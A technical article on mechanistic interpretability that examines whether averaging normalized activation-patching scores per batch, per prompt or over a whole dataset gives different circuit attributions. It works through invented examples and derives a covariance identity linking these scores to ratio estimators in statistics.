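# Do batch-averaged normalized patching scores match full-dataset circuit attributions?

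## Patching scores, baselines and circuits

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, copies the output of a single internal part into a run on a second input, and records how much the network's answer changes. The technique is still central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internals. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) lists uses that range from locating factual associations to automating the search for circuits. Researchers often report the change as a fraction of the difference between two unpatched runs. Prompts in a dataset are processed in batches, and the average score can depend on the stage at which the averaging is done.

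### Circuits and the indirect-object task

The networks are transformer language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and usually an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. At the last position, the model converts this total into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next.

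A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that researchers think carries out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has already occurred, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads, the negative name movers, lower the right name's logit.

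GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the task is still in use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made it one of the four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and ran it on models of up to eight billion parameters. Kadu and colleagues used the original GPT-2 circuit as a test case in November 2026.

### Three runs and a fraction

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the same model. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the experimenter stores the outputs (activations) of the components under study. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda changes the second "John" of the example to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". In the patched run, the experimenter uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's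 output with its value from the clean run, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If this pushes the answer back towards "Mary", the component carries information that separates the two prompts. Many other computations, such as recognising English or expecting a name after "to", are the same on both prompts, so they don't affect the comparison.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. Here that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs, so it is negative when "John" has the higher logit. On the sentences of Wang and colleagues, the clean mean was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives. A component that raises both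 names' logits equally leaves it unchanged. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

Write i for a prompt together with its corrupted partner, and c for a component. Two subtractions then supply the rest:

- patching effect: y_ci = logit difference of the patched run − logit difference of the corrupted run
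- baseline gap: d_i = logit difference of the clean run − logit difference of the corrupted run

The recovery fraction for component c on prompt i is y_ci / d_i. It is 0 when the patch restores none of the clean logit difference and 1 when it restores all of it. The baseline gap d_i is computed without a patch, so it is the same for every component tested on prompt i.

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.0, about the size Nanda gives for this task. Swapping the repeated name roughly negates it, so let the corrupted run have −3.0, which makes the baseline gap 6.0. If patching one attention head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −1.2 (an invented value), the patching effect is −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8. The recovery fraction is then 1.8 / 6.0 = 0.30, although the model still answers "John".

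The fraction can be negative, for example when patching in a negative name mover lowers the logit difference further, and it exceeds 1 when a patch overshoots the clean run. An intermediate value also proves little by itself. Nanda points out that with this symmetric swap, wiping out the logits would give a logit difference of 0, which counts as 50% recovery.

Nanda estimates that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the "John" logit by about 1 relative to "Mary". The bias shifts all three runs equally, so subtracting the corrupted run cancels it from both y_ci and d_i. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs still varies between prompts and with the kind of corruption. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replace the repeated name with a third one, such as "Sally", which leaves the two original names about equally likely. The corrupted logit difference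 is then near 0 instead of −3, and the gap is near 3 instead of 6.

### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

The example copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising does the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it.

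These are different properties. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if A and B both carry the clean signal. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. Suppose instead that either A or B is enough. Then restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect, because B is still clean. Real models have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

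From here on, patching means denoising unless the text specifies noising. The baseline gap is the same for both. Under noising, y_ci / d_i is the share of the gap that remains after corruption, so a value near 1 means that corrupting the component made little difference.

### Why researchers divide by the gap

An effect of 1.8 logits is hard to judge without knowing how many logits there were to restore. Hanna and colleagues normalize because they compare six tasks whose metrics have different ranges. Some tasks use logit differences and others use probability differences, which can never exceed 1. Normalizing also helps when comparing two models with different typical logit differences, or an easy and a hard prompt within one dataset. Mueller and colleagues add that a ratio gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning, unlike a plain difference between circuit and model. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026)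 applies the same formula to circuits in language models that take audio input.

Dividing by each prompt's logit gap makes prompts comparable in one sense, but it can also introduce variation. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, such as +1, but not by a fixed proportion. If that holds, a head that adds 1.8 logits on every prompt scores 0.30 when the gap is 6 and 0.60 when the gap is 3, although its contribution is the same.

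### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. For each component, it subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiplies the result element by element by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation, and sums the products. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. He estimates that the method reduces computation about 30,000-fold when patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Because the method is a linear approximation, it works best for small changes. Nanda found that it worked well for single heads but poorly for the whole residual stream.

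Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the idea to edges, the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. Their edge attribution patching (EAP) works in the noising direction, estimating what corrupting each edge would do to the clean run. On a task of completing Python docstrings, these estimates correlated only weakly with exact patching (R² = 0.27), even though EAP did well overall at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five in their experiments) and produced more faithful circuits on many tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also weight each of those gradients by how much the activation changes over that step.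 Circuits found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with their method, CEAP, as with EAP-IG.

### From scores to a circuit

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a typical circuit search as scoring all the components or edges, then selecting some of them. The score for a whole task is normally a mean over prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, state the underlying assumption that each prompt pair gives a component its own score, and that the mean of these scores over a finite dataset estimates the expected score over all prompts of that kind. The averaged scores may be raw changes in the metric, as in EAP, or normalized effects, as when Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads over 500 prompts.

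Selection then requires a cut-off. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean effect. Syed and colleagues sort edges by absolute score and keep the top k. Ranking by signed score instead would discard heads such as the negative name movers. Hanna and colleagues also use absolute scores but choose edges with a greedy search, which gave them more faithful circuits than a plain ranking.

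Each of these rules turns a continuous score into a yes or a no, so a small shift near the cut-off can add or remove a component. Méloux and colleagues found that small changes to the input data or the settings produced very different circuits. The rules also rely on effects measured one component at a time. Kadu and colleagues show that one generally cannot tell from such measurements whether a head's effect would stay the same if another head changed. They tested this directly on one connection of the indirect-object circuit. When they changed the upstream head, the median shift in what the name mover contributed was small, at 2.62% of the usual contribution.

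Faithfulness is the standard check on the finished circuit. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates the rest, that is, overwrites the remaining activations with values that lack the relevant information. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. If m is the resulting metric, b the full model's metric on the clean prompt and b′ its metric on the corrupted one, then

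faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

When the metric is the logit difference, the denominator is again the baseline gap, so faithfulness is the fraction of that gap that the whole circuit recovers. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and summarise the resulting curve, so that comparisons between methods don't depend on a single size.

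Older scores were calculated differently. Wang and colleagues credit their circuit with 87% of the model's performance because its mean logit difference differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%. They averaged over prompts before comparing, and used zero as the baseline instead of a corrupted run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation, and concluded that the scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

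The order of averaging and dividing is a choice too. Suppose the head adds 1.8 logits to a prompt with a gap of 6 and to another with a gap of 3. Dividing first gives 0.30 and 0.60, which average to 0.45. Adding the effects and the gaps first gives 3.6 logits out of 9, or 0.40. This example doesn't show how far apart the two scores can be over a real dataset, where each batch holds many prompts, or whether the difference can change which components end up in the circuit.

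## Four ways to average a normalized score

We can average a normalized score by adding over all prompts before dividing, or by dividing for each prompt before adding. Code that processes a dataset in batches may divide once per batch, which falls between these two methods. Four scores cover these cases. They all use the same patching effects y_ci and baseline gaps d_i, for N = B × m prompts in B batches of m. They differ in which prompts supply the denominator and in whether division comes before or after averaging.

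### The four formulas

Write Y_cb for the mean patching effect of component c in batch b, D_b for the mean baseline gap in that batch, and D for the mean baseline gap over the whole dataset. The scores are then:

- pooled score: P_c = (Σ_i y_ci) / (Σ_i d_i)
- fixed-baseline score: F_c = (1/B) Σ_b (Y_cb / D)
- batch-averaged score: A_c = (1/B) Σ_b (Y_cb / D_b)
- per-prompt average: R_c = (1/N) Σ_i (y_ci / d_i)

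The pooled score sums the patching effects and the baseline gaps over all N prompts, then divides the first sum by the second. Dividing both sums by N doesn't change the result, so the score equals the mean patching effect divided by the mean baseline gap, which statisticians call a ratio of means. The per-prompt average is a mean of ratios, in which each prompt has its own recovery fraction and all the fractions count equally.

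The other two scores divide once per batch. The batch-averaged score uses only the current batch, for both the effects and the gap. The fixed-baseline score requires D in advance, so every prompt needs a clean and a corrupted run before patching starts. This adds little compute, because the same two runs per prompt serve every component, whereas exact patching of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 further runs per prompt.

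### One component, four prompts

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one attention head on four prompts, which the code processes in two batches of two.

| Batch | Prompt | Patching effect y_ci | Baseline gap d_i | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 5.4 | 15 | |

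The pooled score is 5.4 / 15 = 0.36.

The fixed-baseline score divides each batch's mean effect by the mean gap over the full dataset, D = 15 / 4 = 3.75. The mean effects in the two batches are 1.7 and 1.0, so the scores are 1.7 / 3.75 = 0.453 and 1.0 / 3.75 = 0.267, which again average 0.36. Neither batch score is very informative alone. In batch 1, for example, the head restores 34% of the gap, and the score is higher only because D is smaller than that batch's own gap.

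For the batch-averaged score, the mean gaps are 5 in batch 1 and 2.5 in batch 2. The two fractions are 1.7 / 5 = 0.34 and 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.40, and they average to 0.37.

The per-prompt average is (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.4125, about 15% above the pooled score. Most of the increase comes from prompt 4, which accounts for 1 of the 15 logits in the total gap but gets a quarter of the weight in this average.

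### Batch size runs from one end to the other

The per-prompt average R_c and the pooled score P_c are both special cases of the batch-averaged score A_c. When m = 1, each batch contains one prompt, so the batch gap D_b is that prompt's gap d_i, the mean effect Y_cb is that prompt's effect, and A_c equals R_c. When m = N, a single batch contains every prompt, so D_b is the dataset mean D and A_c equals P_c.

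In the example, batches of one, two and four prompts give scores of 0.4125, 0.37 and 0.36. Two researchers with the same model, prompts and component can therefore report different scores if one uses larger batches because their graphics card has more memory.

Scores at intermediate batch sizes can fall outside the range between the two extremes. If the code pairs prompt 1 with prompt 4 and prompt 2 with prompt 3, the fractions are 2.4 / 7 = 0.343 and 3.0 / 8 = 0.375. Their average is 0.359, slightly below the pooled score. At these intermediate sizes, the result depends on which prompts share a batch as well as on the batch size.

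### Why a fixed baseline makes batching harmless

The fixed-baseline score came out equal to the pooled score in the example, and with equal batches it always does. The proof (own derivation) takes one line. Substitute the definition of the batch mean Y_cb into F_c, and use N = B × m and N × D = Σ_i d_i:

F_c = (1/B) Σ_b (1/m) Σ_(i in b) y_ci / D = (Σ_i y_ci) / (N × D) = (Σ_i y_ci) / (Σ_i d_i) = P_c

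In the second step, D moves outside both sums because it is the same everywhere, and the double sum over batches and the prompts in each batch becomes a single sum over prompts. F_c is therefore a linear function of the patching effects that gives every prompt the same weight, 1 / (N × D).

The batch-averaged score is also linear in the effects, so linearity alone isn't enough. It gives prompt i a weight of 1 / (N × D_b), where b is the prompt's batch. In the example, this weight is 0.05 for prompts in batch 1 and 0.10 for prompts in batch 2, so a logit restored in batch 2 counts twice as much. Moving a prompt to another batch can change its weight and the weights of the other prompts in both batches.

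Splitting the data into equal batches of any size also leaves the per-prompt average, R_c, unchanged if the code divides each prompt's effect by that prompt's own gap before averaging within a batch. Each prompt's fraction is then the same whichever batch it is in. The score depends on batching only when the code computes a denominator from several prompts at once and recomputes it for each batch.

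The proof assumes that all batches have the same size. Suppose a dataset loader splits the four prompts into a batch of three and a batch of one, with mean effects of 1.6 and 0.6. Even with a fixed baseline, the plain average of these means divided by 3.75 is 0.293 instead of 0.36, because prompt 4 gets half the weight. Weighting each batch by its number of prompts gives (3 × 1.6 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 1.35, and 1.35 / 3.75 = 0.36.

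Applying a non-linear step before averaging can also change the result. Mueller and colleagues summarise circuits partly by the circuit-model distance, the area between a circuit's faithfulness curve and the line where faithfulness is 1, which uses the absolute value of 1 minus the faithfulness. If two batches give faithfulness 0.9 and 1.1, the distance computed from their average is 0, but the average of their distances is 0.1. Rankings by absolute score are affected in the same way. A head that raises the logit difference in one batch and lowers it in the next has a small average score, but it looks much more important if the code takes absolute values before averaging.

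Some implementations also fix the subtracted term. They store two constants, the mean clean and mean corrupted logit differences over the dataset, and compute (patched mean − corrupted constant) / (clean constant − corrupted constant) for each batch. The numerator is then no longer the batch's mean patching effect, because the batch's corrupted mean may differ from the dataset's. These differences sum to zero over equal-sized batches, so the final average is still P_c.

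Dividing by a constant other than D distorts the scores less than dividing by a varying gap. If the first batch's gap of 5 is used throughout, the scores become 1.7 / 5 and 1.0 / 5, which average 0.27. This is the pooled score times D / 5. The same factor applies to every component, so the ranking stays the same as long as the constant is positive. However, a fixed cut-off such as "keep every head above 0.3" can keep different heads, because the factor changes every score while the cut-off stays at 0.3.

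### The same algebra for attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates scale with the gradient of the metric. Researchers often use a normalized metric, so the division is part of the function they differentiate.

With a fixed baseline, the metric for a batch is M = (L − L_corr) / D, where L is the batch's mean logit difference and L_corr is a stored constant. Because L_corr and D are both constant, the gradient of M is the gradient of L divided by D, so the estimated effect of every component on every prompt is divided by the same D. If ŷ_ci is the estimate from the plain logit difference, the scores from equal-sized batches average to (Σ_i ŷ_ci) / (N × D), which is the pooled score with estimates in place of exact effects (own derivation).

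This step does not require accurate estimates, so attribution patching can be badly wrong about a component and still give the same wrong estimate at every batch size. The result also holds for EAP-IG, because the same D divides each of the gradients that it averages. If D is positive, leaving out the normalization does not change a ranking or the circuit obtained by keeping the top k edges.

If the metric instead uses each batch's own gap, the gradient in batch b is divided by D_b. If the estimates match the exact effects, the numbers in the table again give 0.37. The distortion is harder to spot than in exact patching because the code calls the metric, runs the backward pass and adds up the products without ever computing a recovery fraction to inspect.

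### What published formulas prescribe

Papers use methods from both ends of this family. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses the pooled form. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the paper studies whether a successful vector recreates the activation the model would produce naturally. It measures the log-probability of a target answer minus that of an alternative on 64 prompts per model. The score is the mean change in this margin divided by the mean change under a reference intervention.

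The reference comes from a run in which they replaced the last token's activation with its correct-prompt value in the chosen layer and every later layer, not from a clean run. The denominator therefore measures the effect of sustained patching, and a score can exceed 1. As with P_c, they computed the two means first and then divided. For confidence intervals, they resampled the prompts 2,000 times and recomputed both means each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty in the denominator.

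On this scale the steering vector scored 0.544 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.824 in Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying a pooled score by its mean denominator converts it back into raw units. The mean denominator was 4.41 nats (natural-log units) in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, so the mean changes were about 2.40 and 2.17 nats. The vector moved Qwen's answers slightly further in absolute terms, although Qwen's normalized score is much lower. A per-prompt average cannot be converted this way.

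*A Implies B* (2024), a study of how Mistral and Gemma models solve small propositional logic problems, also averages before it divides. It copies activations from an altered prompt, which asks about a different variable, into a run on the original prompt. It then averages the patched logit differences over the samples, usually 60, subtracts the mean for the original prompts, and divides by the difference between the altered and original means. Both baselines are dataset means, so this is the version with two stored constants, and splitting the samples into equal-sized batches would not change the result.

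At the other end, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, average recovery fractions. They trained add-on modules that let a fine-tuned model describe how its safety behaviour had changed, then used patching to find where the description arises. Their two runs use the same prompt on different models, one that fine-tuning had made safer and one that it had made riskier. The score is the log-probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier". For each of 10 model pairs and 50 question templates, they copied activations from one model (the donor) into the other (the target) and divided the change in the score by the difference between the two unpatched models' scores. They then swapped donor and target and repeated this. The number reported for a component is the mean of 1,000 fractions, one for each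 direction in each of the 500 combinations of model pair and template.

To handle this design, the pooled score would have to be oriented towards the donor's answer in both directions. Otherwise, swapping the two models reverses the sign of the gap, so the two gaps for each combination sum to zero, and so does the denominator of P_c. The individual fractions don't have this problem, because the swap reverses the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

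Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) also average a per-prompt score in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They patched single directions within a component's activations in GPT-2 small, using pairs of indirect-object sentences that differ in the order of the first two names. A successful patch makes the model favour the wrong name. Their score, the fractional logit difference decrease, is the fall in the logit difference divided by the clean logit difference. No corrupted value is subtracted from the denominator, so a score of 100% means the two names have equal logits.

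Two of the paper's remarks on how to read this average fit the pooled score or the median better. Makelov and colleagues write that it is 0 when the patch leaves the log-odds unchanged on average. That is exactly true of a ratio of means, but not of a mean of ratios. If a patch lowers one prompt's clean logit difference of 2 by 1 and raises another's of 4 by 1, the mean change is 0, but the fractional decreases are 0.50 and −0.25, which average to 12.5%. The paper also takes values above 100% to mean that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. In its own results, one direction in the residual stream scored 111.5%, while the model predicted the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. A mean can exceed 100% when most of the individual values do not, for example because a few prompts have small clean logit differences and therefore large fractional decreases.

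*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the clearest statement of the order of operations, in pseudocode. The paper studies a 370-million-parameter model with a recurrent architecture instead of attention. For each data point, the code subtracts the corrupted logit difference from the patched one, then divides by the absolute difference between the unpatched and corrupted values, or by 1 if they are equal. The patching plots then show averages over 80 data points.

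In the same paper, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso apply edge attribution patching. They take the gradient of the metric, sum each edge's products over token positions and activation dimensions, and average over the batch. If the metric is the normalized logit difference from their pseudocode, each data point's gradient has its own divisor. The attributions are then also per-prompt averages, and would be the same however the data is split into equal-sized batches.

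Some formulas don't specify whether to average before or after normalizing. Mueller and colleagues use the same kind of faithfulness ratio as Hanna and colleagues, with a fully ablated model as the zero point. Their equation has no index for prompts or batches, so it could be either a pooled score computed from dataset means or a recovery fraction for each prompt that still needs averaging.

### Where software leaves the choice open

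None of the five explicit formulas, from the steering study to the Mamba pseudocode, uses the gap of a batch whose size m is between 1 and N. Scores averaged over such batches are more likely to appear in a script than in a methods section, and the design of a common library makes them easy to produce.

TransformerLens is an open-source library for running and patching language models. Its general patching function, as listed in *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), takes the corrupted prompts, the stored clean activations and a user-written metric. For each component, the function runs the model on all the corrupted prompts it was given and passes the complete set of logits to the metric, which must return a single number. The function contains no baseline or division, so any normalization happens inside the user's metric.

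The function also doesn't split the prompts into batches, so a user whose dataset is too large for memory has to call it once per batch and average the resulting tables of scores. If the metric uses two constants computed over the dataset beforehand, the average is the pooled score. If the user builds a new metric for each batch from that batch's clean and corrupted logits, the average is A_c. If the metric divides prompt by prompt and returns the mean, the average is R_c. All three metrics meet the library's requirements.

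*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) leaves even more of the work to the user. It is a library for reward models, which are networks that score a language model's replies during training. Its patching call takes one pair of replies at a time, one preferred and one rejected, and reports how far the reward moves. Users combine the results across pairs themselves, and Nadaf writes that "aggregation across a dataset is plain Python".

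In TransformerLens, the patching function returns one number per component and, on request, a list of the components it patched. The baselines exist only in the user's script, so a reader who has the scores but not the script can't tell whether a score of 0.36 was pooled or batch-averaged.

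## Why the batch average and the pooled score differ

In the four-prompt example, the batch-averaged score was slightly above the pooled score with one pairing of the prompts and slightly below it with another. Both scores average the same batch fractions, but with different weights. The size and sign of the difference depend on how the fraction a component restores varies with the batch's baseline gap. The formulas below assume equal-sized batches with positive mean gaps.

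### Two ways to weight the same fractions

Write r_cb = Y_cb / D_b for the recovery fraction of component c in batch b. The batch-averaged score A_c is the plain mean of these fractions. The pooled score is a mean of them too, as one can see by replacing Y_cb with r_cb × D_b:

P_c = (Σ_b Y_cb) / (Σ_b D_b) = Σ_b w_b r_cb, where w_b = D_b / (Σ_b D_b)

Each weight w_b is batch b's share of the total gap, so the weights add up to 1. A batch with three times the gap of another counts three times as much in the pooled score, but the two count equally in the batch average.

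Suppose an attention head restores 1.4 logits in a batch with a gap of 2, and 1.8 logits in a batch with a gap of 6 (invented numbers).

| Batch | Baseline gap | Patching effect | Recovery fraction | Weight in batch average | Weight in pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The batch average is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.50. The pooled score is 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.40, or 3.2 restored logits out of 8.

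The batch average weights a restored logit three times as much if it comes from batch 1, whereas the pooled score weights all logits equally. An average can weight both the fractions and the logits equally only if all the gaps are the same.

Researchers who measure citations have argued over the same choice. The "crown indicator" of Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies divided a research group's total citations by the total expected for its fields. In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) rewrote this ratio of sums as an average of each publication's own ratio, weighted by its expected citations. In one of their invented examples, a group publishes equally in two subfields and gets the expected number of citations in the first and twice the expected number in the second. If the expected numbers are 10 and 20 citations per publication,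 the ratio of sums is 1.67. Dividing both actual and expected citations in the second subfield by four lowers the ratio of sums to 1.33, although the group performs just as well relative to its fields. The unweighted mean of the ratios is 1.50 in both cases.

Waltman and colleagues concluded that the mean of ratios was better for citations, and their centre began moving to it, but they rejected the view that it is always better. To find the European Union's gross national product per head, one should divide the countries' total product by their total population, because an unweighted average would give a small country as much influence as a large one. So neither weighting is wrong in itself. As in the citation example, the pooled patching score can change while every recovery fraction stays the same. If both batches in the table had a gap of 4 and the head still restored 0.7 and 0.3 of it,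 the pooled score would be 0.50 instead of 0.40.

### The covariance identity

The difference between the two averages has an exact formula, which uses the covariance between the batch fractions and the batch gaps. Covariance is the mean of the products of two quantities minus the product of their means. It is positive if the quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Over the B batches,

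Cov_b(r_cb, D_b) = mean_b(r_cb × D_b) − mean_b(r_cb) × mean_b(D_b).

The product r_cb × D_b is just the patching effect Y_cb, and with equal batches its mean is P_c × D. The mean of the fractions is A_c, and the mean of the batch gaps is D. The right-hand side is therefore P_c × D − A_c × D, and rearranging gives

A_c − P_c = −Cov_b(r_cb, D_b) / D.

The batch average is higher than the pooled score when the component restores a smaller fraction of the gap in batches with larger gaps, and lower when that fraction rises with the gap. If the fraction and the gap are uncorrelated across batches, the scores agree, however much the fraction varies.

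In the two-batch example, the mean fraction is 0.5 and the mean gap is 4. Batch 1's fraction is 0.2 above the mean and its gap is 2 below, while batch 2's fraction is 0.2 below and its gap is 2 above. The product of the two deviations is −0.4 in each batch, so the covariance is −0.4, and −(−0.4) / 4 = 0.10, the difference between the batch average of 0.50 and the pooled score of 0.40. This covariance is the sum of the products divided by the number of batches, B. Many statistical functions divide by B − 1 by default, which would double the answer here.

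The identity also explains why re-pairing the four prompts changes the batch average. When prompts 1 and 2 shared a batch, the batch with the larger gap had the smaller fraction, so the batch average was higher than the pooled score. When prompts 1 and 4 shared a batch, the batch with the larger gap had the larger fraction, so the average was lower than the pooled score.

The formula comes from survey statistics. H. O. Hartley and A. Ross published it in a 1954 *Nature* note on unbiased ratio estimators. Survey statisticians often estimate the ratio of two population means from a sample. The mean of the sampled units' own ratios is generally a biased estimate, meaning that its average over repeated samples differs from the population ratio. According to Worthley (1967), in *Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators*, Hartley and Ross found the exact bias by expanding the covariance of y/x and x, as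 above. The usual treatment of the other common estimator, the ratio of the two sample means, relied on series expansions that gave only approximate values.

*Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013) proves the identity for random variables and credits it to a 1972 paper by J. C. Koop rather than to Hartley and Ross, whose paper appeared 18 years earlier.

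Hartley and Ross then estimated the covariance from the sample and used it to remove the bias. When the sample is the whole population, their corrected mean of ratios exactly equals the ratio of the two population means (own derivation). This applies to a full table of patching results because it contains every batch. The identity follows from arithmetic on the table, without any assumption about how the prompts were sampled.

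Wu and colleagues report a negative correlation of this kind in real circuits, between unfaithfulness (the absolute value of 1 minus the faithfulness) and the size of the model's behaviour, which is the baseline gap when the metric is the logit difference. They found that circuits with low unfaithfulness over the whole population could still score extremely badly on individual samples, and they attribute these bad scores mainly to the correlation rather than to flaws in the circuits.

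A sample's unfaithfulness is the circuit's absolute error divided by the size of the gap, so the identity applies with errors in place of patching effects. A negative correlation between unfaithfulness and gap size makes the mean of the per-sample values larger than the total absolute error divided by the total gap size (own derivation). This correlation is not enough to determine whether averaging would raise or lower faithfulness itself, because faithfulness values of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same unfaithfulness.

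### The intercept and Jensen's inequality

To predict the sign of the covariance, one needs some idea of how a component's effect changes with the gap. The simplest model is a straight line:

Y_cb = a_c + k_c × D_b

The slope k_c is the number of extra logits the component restores for each extra logit of gap. The intercept a_c is the part of the effect that stays the same whatever the gap. If individual prompts lie on such a line, so do the batch means. Dividing by D_b gives the batch fraction, r_cb = k_c + a_c / D_b, and the two scores follow:

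- batch-averaged score: A_c = k_c + a_c × mean_b(1/D_b)
- pooled score: P_c = k_c + a_c / D

The slope cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

A_c − P_c = a_c × [mean_b(1/D_b) − 1/D]

The bracket contains only baseline gaps, so it is the same for every component. By Jensen's inequality, if a function's graph curves upwards, the mean of its values is at least as large as its value at the mean. The graph of 1/x curves upwards for positive x, so the bracket is zero if all the batches have the same gap and positive otherwise.

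Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima (2011) give an elementary proof in *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis*. Adapted to batches, it uses the fact that D times mean_b(1/D_b) equals the average, over all ordered pairs of batches, of the first batch's gap divided by the second's. A batch paired with itself contributes 1. Two batches with different gaps contribute a ratio and its inverse, which sum to more than 2. For gaps of 2 and 6, the four ratios are 1, 1, 1/3 and 3, which average 4/3. The mean of 1/D_b is therefore a third larger than 1/D (0.333 against 0.25), and the bracket is 0.0833.

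The line through the head's two results, 1.4 logits at a gap of 2 and 1.8 at a gap of 6, has slope 0.1 and intercept 1.2. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.0833 gives 0.10, as before.

Because the bracket cannot be negative, the difference has the same sign as the intercept. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that components can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not a fixed proportion. A component that adds a fixed amount has a slope of zero, so its whole effect is in the intercept. With these gaps, the batch average for every such component is 4/3 times the pooled score. If a component lowers the logit difference by a fixed amount, as a negative name mover might, the batch average is more negative than the pooled score. For example, a loss of 1 logit in both batches gives −0.33 when batch-averaged and −0.25 when pooled.

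A component can also have a positive effect and a negative intercept. Suppose the head restored 0.6 logits at a gap of 2 and 2.6 at a gap of 6. These effects also add up to 3.2 logits, so the pooled score is still 0.40. The fractions are 0.30 and 0.43, so the batch average is 0.37. The line has an intercept of −0.4, and multiplying this by 0.0833 gives the difference of −0.03 between the batch average and the pooled score.

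The batch average and the pooled score agree for a component if its effect in each batch is proportional to that batch's gap, because the intercept is then zero and every batch has the same fraction k_c. They also agree for every component if all batches have the same gap, whatever the intercepts.

Statisticians use the same linear model to study ratio estimators. Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, traces the model to work by Durbin in 1959 and by Rao and Webster in 1966. Under this model, the usual estimator, which is the ratio of two sample means, has a bias proportional to the intercept, so the bias is zero when the line passes through the origin. This bias is defined over repeated samples, not for a fixed table of batches. If the batches are random, however, each batch fraction is itself a ratio of two sample means and can have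 this bias.

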